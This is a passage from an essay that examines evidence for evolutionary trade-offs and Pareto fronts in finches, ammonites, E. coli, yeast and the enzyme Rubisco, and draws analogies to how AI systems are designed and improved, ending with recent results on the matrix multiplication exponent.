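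A rival test that also allows for ancestry had found no significant front in either data set, or in the finches. Adler and colleagues point out that this test creates impossible shells, with traits sometimes more than ten times outside the real range, and triangles on average 13 times too large. Their criticism seems right, and it makes the test's negative results hard to trust.

Shared ancestry is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for these two triangles. The refilling of the ammonite triangle supports this, since a handful of survivors had to spread out again each time. But neither result proves that selection produced the shapes. SibSwap shuffles each trait separately, so it also breaks the links that development creates between traits. All ammonites probably grew their shells in similar ways, which might have led them back to the same shapes. Tendler and colleagues note that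 some later ammonites and the group's probable ancestors had shells outside the usual region, so such shells were not impossible. The evidence of a front is weak for the finches, because there are only six species.

### How close are species to the best possible design?

Even a genuine triangle would not show that species can no longer improve at all the tasks at once. The method assumes that evolution drives organisms towards Pareto optimality, as is stated explicitly for *ParTIpy*, a newer version of the software. Given that assumption, it infers which tasks conflict. It does not measure how well any animal performs them, so it cannot measure how far the animal is from the attainable front.

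For example, suppose a more efficient jaw muscle made every finch 20% better at both cracking seeds and probing flowers. Multiplying both performance functions by 1.2 doesn't move the archetypes, so the best beak shapes would stay the same. This would be a Pareto improvement, but a biologist who measured only beaks would see no change.

Ammonites are probably the best biological support for Kelly and Hoel. If the triangle of ammonite shell shapes does reflect trade-offs, the same conflicts lasted for roughly 300 million years, and selection never removed them within that body plan. Ammonites may still have improved in ways that shell shape doesn't record, such as better muscles or senses.

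The polytope also depends on a fixed set of tasks. When a new task appears, such as flight, species can leave the old shape and evolve towards a new corner. According to *Multi-objective optimality in biology*, biologists think this happens when a lineage reuses a part that evolved for something else. Wings may have begun as appendages that radiated heat, grown large enough for gliding, and then improved through selection for flight. Nobody could have predicted the flight archetype from the corners of the earlier triangle. An AI system that acquires a new kind of tool or memory could leave its old front in the same way.

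Some tasks don't conflict. If one task depends only on the beak and another only on plumage, a single bird can be the best at both. Shoval and colleagues extend this to groups of traits. A bird's beak may have to compromise between seeds and insects, and its feet between walking and grasping branches, but any beak can go with any feet, so the conflicts stay within each part. Researchers usually choose traits that they already suspect of conflicting, so we can't use the published triangles to estimate how common trade-offs are overall.

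Living things can also work around a conflict that they can't remove. The bacterium *E. coli* devotes more of its gene activity to growth when food is plentiful and shifts towards surviving stress as conditions get worse. Across four growth media, its activity stays close to one straight line. Part of that pattern is arithmetic, because the data are shares of a total, but a cell does have a limited capacity to make proteins. It can't grow and protect itself at full strength at the same time, but it can shift its capacity to whichever matters more in the current conditions.

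Leaf-cutter ant colonies handle trade-offs between tasks by dividing the work. When ants from a single nest are plotted by their traits, they form a triangle whose corners correspond to nursing, foraging and fighting. No ant is best at all three, but the colony has specialists in each, along with generalists that can switch jobs in an emergency. A team of specialized AI models could divide work in the same way.

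To find out whether joint gains are still possible, biologists have to measure performance directly. A single mutant that did better than existing forms at every task would show that those forms were not on the attainable front. Researchers could also start with an organism that does badly at every task, let it evolve for many generations under conditions that require all the tasks, and record whether it keeps improving at all of them together. This is impractical with finches, but microbes reproduce fast enough to try it in the laboratory.

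## Does continued selection run out of joint gains?

In experimental evolution, biologists can grow a population of microbes under controlled conditions for thousands of generations. Many microbes survive freezing, so biologists can then thaw the original strain and measure how the evolved population differs from it at each task.

### The longest experiment

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, his laboratory moves 1% of each culture into fresh medium with a small amount of glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the next transfer, in about 6.6 generations. The populations have now gone through more than 75,000 generations, and the laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations.

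To measure fitness, researchers mix evolved bacteria with the ancestor and count how many times each doubles. Fitness is the ratio of the two counts, so a fitness of 1.5 means that the evolved bacteria double three times while the ancestor doubles twice. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, describe two curves that Michael Wiser and colleagues had fitted to the first 50,000 generations in 2013. With w for fitness and t for the number of generations, they are

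w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

The first curve approaches a ceiling of about 1.70. The second, a power law, has no ceiling, but in the long run each tenfold increase in time multiplies fitness by only about 1.24. The power law fitted the data better. When Wiser and colleagues fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted later fitness accurately, while the curve with a ceiling consistently underestimated it.

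Lenski and colleagues then tested both curves on newer samples, using more than 1,100 competitions. They had to leave out three populations, including one that had evolved the ability to eat citrate, a chemical in the medium that the ancestor could not use. The other nine all improved between generations 40,000 and 50,000, and again between 50,000 and 60,000.

| | Gain in fitness from generation 40,000 to 60,000 |
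|---|---|
| Curve with a ceiling | 1.3% |
| Power law | 3.9% |
| Observed average | 5.1% |

Selection was still improving the bacteria's fitness after 60,000 generations in a constant environment, but progress had become very slow. If the power law continues to hold, the bacteria will reach twice the ancestor's fitness after about 290,000 generations, or nearly 120 years of daily transfers. This is good evidence that diminishing returns matter more than trade-offs or ceilings.

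Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the competitions and found that the long-term trend held whether they measured fitness per generation or per daily cycle. But the choice of measure changed which populations ranked highest at almost every time point.

However, fitness is a single score, like the combined index METR used to assess Anthropic, so it can rise while some part of performance gets worse. *The stagnation paradox* (2021) points out that a fitter strain in this experiment need not grow faster than its ancestor when the two are grown in separate flasks. Under these conditions, the evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor, partly because their cells are larger. Lenski's curve therefore shows that gains in competitive ability continue, but it doesn't show that they are joint gains.

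### Where new improvements come from

Progress slows partly because of diminishing returns, which are not a trade-off. A mutation that helps a poorly adapted strain usually helps a well-adapted one less. According to *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* (2021), the same pattern appears in yeast and several other organisms.

The supply of helpful mutations can also shrink. Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024), in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, inserted a piece of DNA at more than 100,000 places in the genomes of the ancestor and its descendants. An insertion usually disables the gene it lands in. In one population, 6.8% of the insertions helped the ancestor, 4.3% helped a descendant after 2,000 generations, and 3.2% helped one after 15,000. The harmful share stayed at about a fifth.

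The mutations that helped the later strain were also mostly different from those that helped the ancestor. Of the insertions that helped the ancestor, only 5.9% still helped after 2,000 generations, while 77% had become neutral and 17% harmful. About 90% of those that helped the later strain would have been neutral or harmful in the ancestor. Couce and colleagues suggest redundancy as one reason. Once one mutation has switched off a wasteful process, another that does the same brings no further benefit.

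Each change closes off some improvements and makes others possible, which counts against the idea that a species gradually uses up a fixed stock of them. The method can't measure the full supply, though, because it mostly tests disabled genes and misses many of the subtler changes that refine how a gene works.

Progress can also become rapid again when the task changes. In *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* (2026), bacteria became 56% fitter in 1,000 generations when nitrogen was scarce. Bacteria that spent 1,000 generations in the medium of Lenski's experiment, where carbon is scarce, showed no significant change in fitness.

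Some abilities may improve late simply because others improve first. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (2026) notes that gains in Lenski's populations slowed sharply between 15,000 and 20,000 generations, and that the range of genes with apparently helpful mutations changed at about the same time. It proposes that progress in many parts of the cell had stalled until then because small improvements in those parts could not compete with bigger ones elsewhere. If this is right, an ability that failed to improve for thousands of generations may not have been at its limit.

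One population does seem to be stuck. It had the lowest fitness of the nine that Lenski and colleagues measured, which should have left it the most room to improve, yet it gained only 2.5% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the least of any. Its DNA contains many insertions by a mobile genetic element, and Lenski and colleagues speculate that these broke genes that later mutations could otherwise have refined. The other populations, descended from the same ancestor, did better in the same medium, so this one's limit must come from the path it took and not from what *E. coli* can do. Unlike bacteria, AI developers can return to an earlier version of a model and take a different path.

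### Lost abilities

Bacteria that live only on glucose don't need to digest anything else. After 20,000 generations on glucose, clones from Lenski's populations had lost fitness on a variety of other foods. Losses like these have two main explanations, and only one involves a trade-off.

In antagonistic pleiotropy, the same mutation that improves fitness on glucose reduces it in other environments. In mutation accumulation, the losses come from separate mutations that have no effect on glucose. These spread by chance because selection no longer removes mutations that damage unused genes. If accumulation is the cause, a population that sometimes had to use its old abilities could keep them without giving up any of its gains.

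Cooper and Lenski argued for antagonistic pleiotropy in 2000. If mutation accumulation were the main cause, the several populations that had evolved much higher mutation rates should have lost more abilities, but they hadn't. Most of the losses also came early, when helpful mutations were spreading fastest. In 2014, Leiby and Marx came to the opposite conclusion. They measured growth on each food directly after 50,000 generations and found some gains and far fewer losses than the earlier tests of cell respiration had suggested. In their measurements, the populations with high mutation rates had more losses.

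The later study seems more convincing on the extent of the losses, because growth matters more directly to fitness than respiration does. But it covers a longer period, so pleiotropy could have contributed early on, when adaptation was fast, and accumulation later, when damaging mutations had had more time to build up. For AI, accumulation would be the less worrying explanation, because if an ability declines only because nobody tests it, testing can protect it.

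Selection can also have the hidden drawback of making bacteria depend on more of their genes. Couce and colleagues found that 77 genes the ancestor could do without had become essential in at least one population after 50,000 generations. Another 97 genes changed from essential to nonessential, but mostly in a single population that had duplicated large stretches of its DNA. In the other populations, more genes became essential than stopped being so, which means the evolved bacteria could usually survive the loss of fewer genes than their ancestor.

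### Adapting to cold

In *An Experimental Test of Evolutionary Trade-Offs During Temperature Adaptation*, Bennett and Lenski (2007) tested whether bacteria that adapt to cold must get worse in heat. They used 24 lines of *E. coli* with a common ancestor. Each line had spent 2,000 generations at 32°C, 37°C or 42°C, or alternating between 32°C and 42°C. All 24 then spent another 2,000 generations at 20°C, close to the lowest temperature at which the ancestor could maintain its numbers.

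The lines gained an average of 0.118 in fitness at 20°C, on a scale where the ancestor's fitness is 1. At 40°C they lost an average of 0.094, with a single line accounting for about a fifth of the total loss. Fifteen lines lost fitness significantly at 40°C, eight showed no significant change, and one improved. That line gained 0.122 at 40°C and 0.086 at 20°C. Bennett and Lenski had not expected this, so they repeated the measurement with twice as many replicates and got the same result.

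Gains in the cold had almost no correlation with losses in the heat (0.006), and the line with the biggest gain had no significant loss. If each improvement in the cold came with a fixed loss in the heat, the lines that gained most should also have lost most. However, the gains at 20°C were fairly similar across lines, which would make a relationship harder to detect. The temperatures at which the lines had lived earlier made no significant difference either.

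Hoel claims that a gain in one environment probably always reduces fitness in others, and these results are strong evidence against "always". They fit the weaker claim that losses are common in abilities that are not under selection. None of the lines had to survive at 40°C during those last 2,000 generations, so the experiment can't show how many would have kept their heat tolerance if they had needed it.

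Bennett and Lenski also describe how to identify the cause of a loss by changing the mutated genes back one at a time. Under antagonistic pleiotropy, restoring the old version of a gene should improve fitness in the heat but reduce it in the cold. Under mutation accumulation, it should improve fitness in the heat without reducing it in the cold. They had not yet done this for their own lines, but a study of yeast did something similar.

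### Yeast adapted to scarcity

In *Hunger Artists*, Wenger, Piotrowski and colleagues (2011) tested five yeast clones that had evolved separately for 250 to 460 generations with plenty of oxygen but very little glucose. As expected, all five were fitter than their ancestor in those conditions. They were also fitter when both glucose was scarce and oxygen was absent, and when they had to live on small amounts of acetate instead of glucose.

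The advantage disappeared when glucose was plentiful, and nearly all the clones had a lower maximum growth rate than the ancestor. In cultures regularly transferred to fresh medium, they were at most about 1% fitter than the ancestor. When glucose was plentiful but nitrogen was scarce, the ancestor beat all five clones.

Wenger and colleagues traced part of the slower growth in plentiful glucose to a single genetic change. One clone had extra copies of two genes for proteins that bring glucose into the cell. The extra copies help when glucose is scarce, but taking in too much glucose is toxic. Yeast with the extra copies and no other adaptive mutations grew more slowly in plentiful glucose than sister cells without them, so this change is a clear case of antagonistic pleiotropy.

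Kelly and Hoel are right that such conflicts exist, but this one may be avoidable. Yeast already switches between several kinds of glucose transporter as the supply changes. A cell that made the extra transporters only when glucose was scarce could perhaps get the benefit without most of the harm, though Wenger and colleagues did not test this. If they had tested only the three kinds of scarcity, the clones would have looked better in every condition.

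### One mutation after another

The most detailed evidence on joint gains comes from yeast that has to do two things well in turn. It first ferments fresh glucose into ethanol, then uses oxygen to respire the ethanol once the glucose has run out. The two processes involve different genes and proteins, and both affect how many descendants a cell leaves before the next transfer to fresh glucose.

Kinsler, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A high-resolution two-step evolution experiment in yeast*, measured them separately. Each lineage carries a DNA barcode, a short sequence that identifies it, so researchers can grow hundreds of mutants together and follow each one by sequencing. The first day of a growth cycle includes about 16 hours of fermentation and 4 of respiration, and the second day is all respiration. If F₁ and F₂ are a mutant's fitness over one-day and two-day cycles, its performance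 per hour is

respiration = (F₂ − F₁)/24

fermentation = (F₁ − 4 × respiration)/16

For example, a mutant with F₁ = 0.60 and F₂ = 1.08 has an advantage of 0.02 per hour in respiration and 0.0325 per hour in fermentation.

In an earlier experiment with two-day cycles, about 85% of the first helpful mutations improved both fermentation and respiration. They gave advantages of up to 120% per cycle, or about 15% per generation. Most affected one of two signalling pathways that promote cell growth in response to glucose. These pathways already coordinate fermentation and respiration, so a single change to one of them can improve both, whereas Fisher's model treats mutations as steps in random directions.

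Li, Petrov and Sherlock (2019) also evolved yeast in conditions that favoured either fermentation or respiration. Kinsler and colleagues report that no single mutation in that study achieved both the best fermentation and the best respiration seen among the mutants. The yeast therefore had a Pareto front even at this first step, although most of the helpful single mutations still improved on the ancestor at both tasks.

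Kinsler and colleagues then evolved five of the first-step mutants further. Some populations had two-day cycles for about 176 generations. Others had three-day cycles, which added more respiration and 12 hours of stationary phase, when food has run out and cells must survive without dividing. The table compares each second-step mutant with its immediate parent and excludes those that had doubled their whole genome.

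| Mutants | Better at both | Better at respiration, worse at fermentation |
|---|---|---|
| First step, two-day cycles | 85% | at most 15% |
| Second step, two-day cycles | 35% | 61% |
| Second step, three-day cycles | 13% | 86% |

The shift was strongest in descendants of the fittest parent. Only 17% of its second-step mutants from two-day cycles improved both processes, compared with 65% for two of the other parents. This fits Connallon and colleagues' prediction that trade-offs become more common as an organism approaches its optima, but five parents are too few to establish a trend.

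Some of the apparent trade-offs could be measurement error. F₁ has opposite effects in the two formulas, so an error in it makes a mutant look better at one process and worse at the other. But such errors can't easily explain so big a shift, because Kinsler and colleagues measured the first-step and second-step mutants together, by the same method. The table also leaves out genome doubling, a common change that improved yeast cells at both processes, with an average benefit of 63% per cycle at the second step.

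Over the two steps together, the yeast became better at respiration, and none of the mutants was significantly worse at fermentation than the original ancestor. The second mutation typically reversed some of the fermentation gain from the first. Similarly, a new version of an AI model may be worse at some task than the last version but still at least as good as the one before that, so comparing it only with the last version can make a trade-off look more serious than it is.

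### Is the limit in the mutations or in the yeast?

Kinsler and colleagues found no sign that the second experiment rewarded respiration more (r = −0.02, p = 0.74), which could have explained the shift. Fermentation also hadn't reached a physiological maximum, another possible explanation. When they evolved yeast with one-day cycles, which mainly reward fermentation, one mutant reached an advantage of 6.7% per hour, compared with 5.7% for the best mutant from the longer cycles. This alone doesn't show that fermentation could improve together with respiration.

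The number of available mutations explains more. In one set of populations, Kinsler and colleagues compared mutants with similar overall fitness. They found 41 in which mutations in two groups of genes improved respiration at the expense of fermentation, and only five in which mutations in two genes improved both. Mutations that improved both were about as useful to the yeast, but fewer of them were available.

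A few rare clones had three or four helpful mutations. Three of these clones improved at both respiration and fermentation, even though most of their individual mutations favoured one or the other. One clone, for example, combined a mutation that helps only respiration with another that probably helps only fermentation. The fittest clones had an advantage of up to 340% per cycle over the original ancestor, far more than any single mutation had achieved. But another clone with several mutations continued to specialize in respiration.

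Kinsler and colleagues conclude that the yeast were limited by what one mutation could do, given how the cell's genes are connected, and not by their physiology. In other words, the yeast had come close to the front reachable by single mutations, but the attainable front was further out. This is probably the best biological evidence that engineered systems can escape such trade-offs, because an engineer can make several changes at once and test only the final result. It also supports the view that other limits matter more, since joint gains that take several mutations arrive more slowly. But three or four mutations are very few, and the experiment can't show how far out the attainable front is.

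Joint gains are rarer if we include stationary phase as a third task. Of the 109 second-step mutants from two-day cycles that improved both fermentation and respiration, 53 became significantly worse at surviving stationary phase and only seven became better. If we define a Pareto improvement as a gain in both fermentation and respiration without a significant loss in stationary phase, the published counts imply that at least 55% of first-step mutations were Pareto improvements, but only 18% of second-step ones.

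The yeast with three-day cycles had to survive stationary phase, and 79% of their mutants got better at it. But only five of the 202 mutants improved at both stationary phase and fermentation. Kelly and Hoel would expect this. However, the result covers only short sequences of mutations, and nobody has shown that a clone with more mutations could not improve at all three tasks.

### Early and late starvation

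Tarkington, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental evolution of yeast reveals trade-offs between early and late stationary phase*, found a trade-off within stationary phase. They grew yeast on glycerol and ethanol and waited between 2 and 10 days before each transfer. The yeast stopped growing after 2 days, so some populations had no stationary phase and others had up to 8 days of it. After 128 to 200 generations, they sequenced 480 clones that were likely to be adaptive. They estimated performance in each period by comparing fitness over cycles of different lengths.

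Mutants that did well in stationary phase after growing on glucose tended to do well after growing on glycerol and ethanol too. But those that did best during the first two days of stationary phase tended to do worse between days 6 and 10 of the cycle. Tarkington and colleagues calculated the two scores from separate measurements to avoid a shared error affecting both.

The most striking evidence comes from clones with mutations in *SMF2*, a gene that helps cells transport metals. All 77 did better than the ancestor early in stationary phase, and all but one did worse late in it. Even among these clones, those with the biggest early gains tended to have the biggest late losses. Late performance accounted for 33% to 47% of the variation in early performance.

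Choosing only fit clones, like choosing AI models by their total score, can create a negative correlation between two abilities that don't conflict. This may have happened with the clones from 10-day cycles, which needed both abilities. It doesn't explain the pattern in *SMF2*, because 69 of the 77 clones came from 6-day cycles, which ended before late stationary phase began. A more serious problem, which Tarkington and colleagues acknowledge, is that a longer cycle also changes the condition of the cells when they reach fresh food. Some of what looks like poor late survival could therefore be slow recovery after the transfer.

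This experiment gives Kelly and Hoel some of their strongest support, because different mutations in the same gene repeatedly produced the same conflict. It also includes two improvements that combine badly. In the populations with 6-day cycles, 47% of the clones had an extra copy of chromosome 11 and 38.5% had a mutation in *SMF2*, but only one had both. That clone was less fit than all but one of the others with *SMF2* mutations.

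Still, repeated mutations in one gene mostly show what that gene can do. In Kinsler and colleagues' work, the clones that most clearly escaped a trade-off had three or four helpful mutations, often in different genes. The equivalent test here would be to evolve yeast for much longer with 10-day cycles, which reward survival in both periods, and see whether any clones improve in both.

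## Can a trade-off be designed away?

Laboratory selection can reveal a trade-off in a few months, but biologists have argued for decades over one in Rubisco, the enzyme that plants, algae and many bacteria use to take carbon from carbon dioxide (CO₂). Rubisco is probably the most abundant protein on Earth, and most life depends on it. Yet it is slow and sometimes reacts with oxygen instead of CO₂. Many biologists concluded that its chemistry prevents it from being both fast and accurate. They can now test that conclusion with large collections of Rubisco mutants.

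### Speed, affinity and accuracy

Rubisco attaches CO₂ to a five-carbon sugar, and the result splits into two three-carbon molecules that the cell can use. If Rubisco attaches oxygen instead, one of the two products is a waste molecule. Recycling this waste takes energy and releases about one CO₂ for every two oxygen molecules attached.

Three numbers describe how well the enzyme works. Its speed, v, is the number of CO₂ molecules it fixes per second when CO₂ is unlimited. K is the CO₂ concentration at which, without oxygen, it runs at half that speed, so a low K means a high affinity for CO₂. Its specificity, S, measures how strongly it favours CO₂ over oxygen at equal concentrations.

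These properties could conflict because Rubisco has no separate binding step that sorts the two gases. According to *Photorespiratory Engineering from an Evolutionary Perspective*, a 2026 review, Rubisco distinguishes between them mostly by how easily each reacts with the sugar, so a change that improves this selectivity can also affect other steps of the reaction.

*Cross-species analysis traces adaptation of Rubisco toward optimality in a low-dimensional landscape* (Savir, Noor and colleagues, 2010) provides the best-known evidence for a conflict. It covers 28 Rubiscos from 27 species, though only 16 had complete data. On logarithmic axes the enzymes lay close to a single line, which accounted for about 91% of the variation. Along this line, K rises as v² and S falls roughly as 1/√v. An enzyme that is twice as fast therefore needs four times as much CO₂ to reach half its maximum speed and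 is about 30% less specific.

Savir and colleagues found that affinity matters more than specificity for how much carbon the enzyme fixes. Without oxygen, their line gives a rate of

v / (1 + 1.3v²/C)

where C is the CO₂ concentration in micromoles per litre. The table applies this formula to a slow enzyme and a fast one. The lower concentration is typical of C₃ plants, such as wheat and rice, and the higher one of C₄ plants, such as maize.

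| Speed v (per second) | Rate at C = 8 | Rate at C = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 7.8 | 0.7 | 3.9 |

Each of the two enzymes is close to the best on the line at one concentration but worse than the other enzyme at the second concentration. Most real species have an enzyme that suits their CO₂ supply. Savir and colleagues concluded that single mutations could not improve Rubisco significantly.

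### Chemistry or ancestry?

The pattern became much weaker as biologists measured more species. In the 2010 data, v and K had a correlation of 0.95, so each accounted for about 90% of the variation in the other. *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off* (Bouvier, Emms and colleagues, 2021) reports that the figure was 23% in a larger dataset that Avi Flamholz and colleagues published in 2019. Speed accounted for 31% of the variation in specificity.

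Bouvier and colleagues then objected, as Edelaar had about finches, that related species are not independent data points. When they analysed 137 flowering plants and corrected for shared ancestry, speed still accounted for 31% of the variation in K, but for only 8% of the variation in specificity. Across all the photosynthetic organisms they studied, ancestry explained 56% of the variation in the enzyme's properties, and all the trade-offs combined explained 8%.

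Some researchers think Rubisco has simply changed too slowly to adapt well. Cells need enormous amounts of it, and it has to fit the helper proteins that fold and assemble it, so it can tolerate few mutations. *Rubisco is evolving for improved catalytic efficiency and CO2 assimilation in plants* reports that the gene for the enzyme's main part has evolved more slowly than over 98% of other genes, but that the enzyme is still improving in plants.

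In *Rubisco catalytic adaptation is mostly driven by photosynthetic conditions*, Tcherkez and Farquhar dispute how Bouvier and colleagues calculated the effect of ancestry and argue that the conditions for photosynthesis matter more. The two explanations are hard to separate when close relatives live in similar conditions. *Red Rubiscos and opportunities for engineering green plants*, a 2022 review, describes another analysis, in which the conflict between speed and specificity was weaker than biologists had thought, but enzymes more efficient with CO₂ still tended to be more efficient with oxygen. It also notes that Rubiscos from red algae and their relatives tend to combine high specificity with a smaller loss of speed.

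A weak correlation doesn't rule out a trade-off, though. If the line is an upper limit, species that haven't reached it will scatter below it, which weakens the correlation without moving the limit. Savir and colleagues had suggested a better test, making many mutants and seeing where they fall. If chemistry allows only combinations on the line, the mutants should stay close to it, whereas if selection has pushed species up to a limit, many mutants should be worse in every respect.

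### Testing the mutants

*A map of the rubisco biochemical landscape* (Prywes, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) came close to this test on a bacterial Rubisco. The team made 8,760 of the 8,835 possible versions with one amino acid changed, and put them into *E. coli* that could grow only if its Rubisco worked. About 72% of the changes were harmful, and fewer than 0.14% seemed to help. By varying the CO₂ supply, the team also estimated affinity and maximum rate separately for 5,687 of the mutants.

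Most single changes seemed to reduce both speed and affinity, which supports the idea of an upper limit. A very few improved affinity about threefold. When Prywes and colleagues purified two of these, they found that each had lost speed roughly in proportion, while specificity hadn't changed. So the trade-off between speed and affinity held in this enzyme, but the better-known one between speed and specificity did not appear.

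Nature does not seem to contain a very fast Rubisco either. In *Rubisco is slow across the tree of life*, de Pins, Malbranke and colleagues (2025) screened about 500 natural versions and found none that exceeded roughly 30 reactions per second. They suggest that the enzyme has probably reached "Pareto optimality". But they measured only speed, which could have a limit without any trade-off. Their better evidence for a trade-off is that the faster versions mostly come from species that live with little oxygen or concentrate CO₂ around the enzyme.

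Engineers have since improved the tobacco enzyme in ways that are hard to reconcile with Pareto optimality. *Machine learning–assisted directed evolution of plant Rubisco* (McDonald, Lin et al., 2026) used a model trained on 12 million predicted protein structures to find candidate sites to change. One of the resulting single changes, I465V, improved affinity for CO₂ in air by about 25% with no measurable change in speed or specificity, which is a Pareto improvement on these three measures. Another, T391I, made the enzyme 29% faster and raised its efficiency in air by 43%. Efficiency here is speed divided by K, so K must have fallen by about 10%, and a lower K means higher affinity. T391I therefore improved both speed and affinity, the pair with the strongest evidence of a conflict.

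Tobacco may not have evolved I465V already because the gene evolves slowly, as Bouvier and colleagues reported. Another possible explanation is that the change has a drawback in living leaves that laboratory tests don't detect. McDonald and colleagues showed that improved versions can assemble inside leaf cells, but not that they make a crop grow better.

The model also made the search far more efficient. Sixty-four of about 400 variants became more common under selection, whereas an earlier search with random mutations had found 46 in about 500,000. However, bacteria whose enzyme combined the five best changes grew slightly worse than those with T391I alone, and those with ten or twenty changes didn't grow at all.

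Changes that do harm separately can help when combined. Hoffmann, Knave and colleagues (2026) tested about 15,000 variants of another bacterial Rubisco in *The fitness landscape of a form II rubisco in a photosynthetic bacterium*. One set of three changes reduced fitness, and so did a fourth change on its own, but all four together made the enzyme significantly fitter than the one they started with. This is a real case of design D from the first section, which a developer could reach only through edits that are harmful on their own. The team also purified two of their best variants. Both reacted less efficiently with oxygen, and one was also faster.

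Together, the mutants suggest that the trade-off is partly real. Mutants move along the line easily and rarely move past it, although several have done so with a single change. The original line probably showed how far evolution had gone rather than the limit set by chemistry.

### How C₄ plants get around the problem

C₄ plants evolved another solution. Their outer leaf cells capture CO₂ with an enzyme that, unlike Rubisco, doesn't react with oxygen, and store it in a four-carbon acid. The acid moves to inner cells, which release the CO₂ around Rubisco at ten or more times the concentration in a C₃ leaf. In the table above, the higher concentration alone raises the slow enzyme's rate from 1.2 to 2.3.

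With so much CO₂ available, Rubisco benefits less from high affinity and more from speed. Bouvier and colleagues found that it averages 4.2 reactions per second in C₄ plants, compared with 3.2 in C₃ plants, but its specificity is 12% lower and its K is 23% higher. These differences remained after they corrected for ancestry. So the enzyme seems to have moved along its old trade-off after the plant had made affinity and specificity less important.

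C₄ plants spend energy moving CO₂ between cells and come to depend on doing so. Savir and colleagues calculated that the fast Rubisco of cyanobacteria, which also concentrate CO₂, would reach only 32% of the best possible rate at the CO₂ concentration in a C₃ leaf. Engineers still find the approach promising, and *Not just Rubisco*, a 2026 review, describes efforts to give C₃ crops the compartments in which cyanobacteria and algae concentrate CO₂.

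AI developers can also change a model's surroundings, for example by adding an automatic checker. Suppose a careful model produces one proof an hour and is right 90% of the time, while a hasty one produces ten and is right 30% of the time. Without a checker, the hasty model is nearly useless, because seven of its ten proofs are wrong and nobody knows which. With a program that rejects every faulty proof, the hasty model delivers three correct proofs an hour and the careful one only 0.9. The checker provides the reliability that the hasty model lacks, much as the C₄ leaf keeps oxygen out. But the checker has to examine ten proofs an hour, and a model tuned to work with it will do badly on questions that no program can check, such as which experiment is worth running.

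### Other ways to relax a conflict

Sometimes one part has two jobs, and duplicating it lets each copy specialize in one. In some yeasts, a single protein both detects the sugar galactose and begins to break it down. The cell needs a little of this protein before galactose arrives, to detect it, and a lot only afterwards, to break it down, so no single level of gene activity suits both jobs. The gene was duplicated in an ancestor of baker's yeast, and each copy came to specialize in one job.

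Many large AI models contain separate expert networks for a similar reason. A small network called a router sends each piece of text to a few of the experts, so training on one kind of text interferes less with the others. The main new drawback is the memory required. If a layer has 64 equal experts and uses two at a time, it needs the computing power of two but the memory of all 64. Each expert also trains on an average of only one thirty-second of the text, so different experts may have to learn the same things separately. Developers who split the work among separate models instead have to coordinate them, which may take many more tokens. Toby Ord estimates that sixteen agents needed about four times as many as one.

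A system can also keep both options and switch between them. De Pins and colleagues describe several bacteria that need oxygen but carry a fast Rubisco suited to low-oxygen conditions alongside a second Rubisco. The bacteria probably use the fast one only when oxygen is scarce. To switch, a cell must detect its conditions and respond in time.

For AI, the equivalent is to send each request to the most suitable model or tool, such as a calculator for arithmetic, but the router can make mistakes. Perfect routing between the first section's designs A (60, 60) and B (80, 50) would score (80, 60) on coding and planning, which dominates both. If the router picks the wrong design 10% of the time, the combined system scores (78, 59). It then dominates neither design, though most users would accept one point less than A on planning for 18 points more on coding.

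The simplest remedy is to add resources. Plants compensate for a slow Rubisco by making a lot of it. *Understanding carboxysomes to enhance carbon fixation in crops*, a 2025 review, puts it at 30–50% of all leaf protein. Making that much Rubisco takes a lot of nitrogen, which is often scarce, and it doesn't make the enzyme more accurate, so doubling the amount also doubles the mistakes. Similarly, a larger AI model has more room for skills that compete for the same parameters, but it costs more to train and run, and size alone won't fix a bad training objective.

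### Limits that no redesign removes

All of these remedies work within limits that no design can escape. A leaf can't store more energy in sugar than it absorbs from light, and a C₄ plant has to power its CO₂ pump from the same supply. AI systems are subject to the same law of conservation of energy.

A fixed budget is also unavoidable, because an hour of computing spent on one experiment can't be spent on another. But redesign can change what each share achieves. Suppose Rubisco makes up 40% of a leaf's protein and an engineer makes it 43% more efficient, as the T391I mutation did in the laboratory. If the whole gain carried over to the leaf, it could fix the same amount of carbon with 28% of its protein and use the other 12 percentage points for something else. If it moved only part of that protein, it could get better at both, even though the shares would still add up to 100%.

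Mathematics also sets limits, and the best recent example is matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in modern AI. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. The matrix multiplication exponent is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) recounts how researchers lowered the best known upper bound on it. The last column of the table ignores constant factors, which can be large.

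| Best known method | Exponent | Operations for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious method | 3 | 1,000 billion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 174 billion |
| By 2024 | 2.371 | 3 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |

The best known upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent had nearly stalled at about 2.37, though many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2. An AI-generated proof from OpenAI then lowered the bound to 9/4, and several mathematicians found their own proofs. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm.

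The mathematicians Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam also showed that this kind of argument could never get below 9/4. That was a limit on one method, like a reachable front, and a different method might still have done better. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can get below 9/4. The proof shows that a faster algorithm could repeatedly shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separately proved minimum. Since that is impossible, the exponent is exactly 9/4. OpenAI also formalized this result in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

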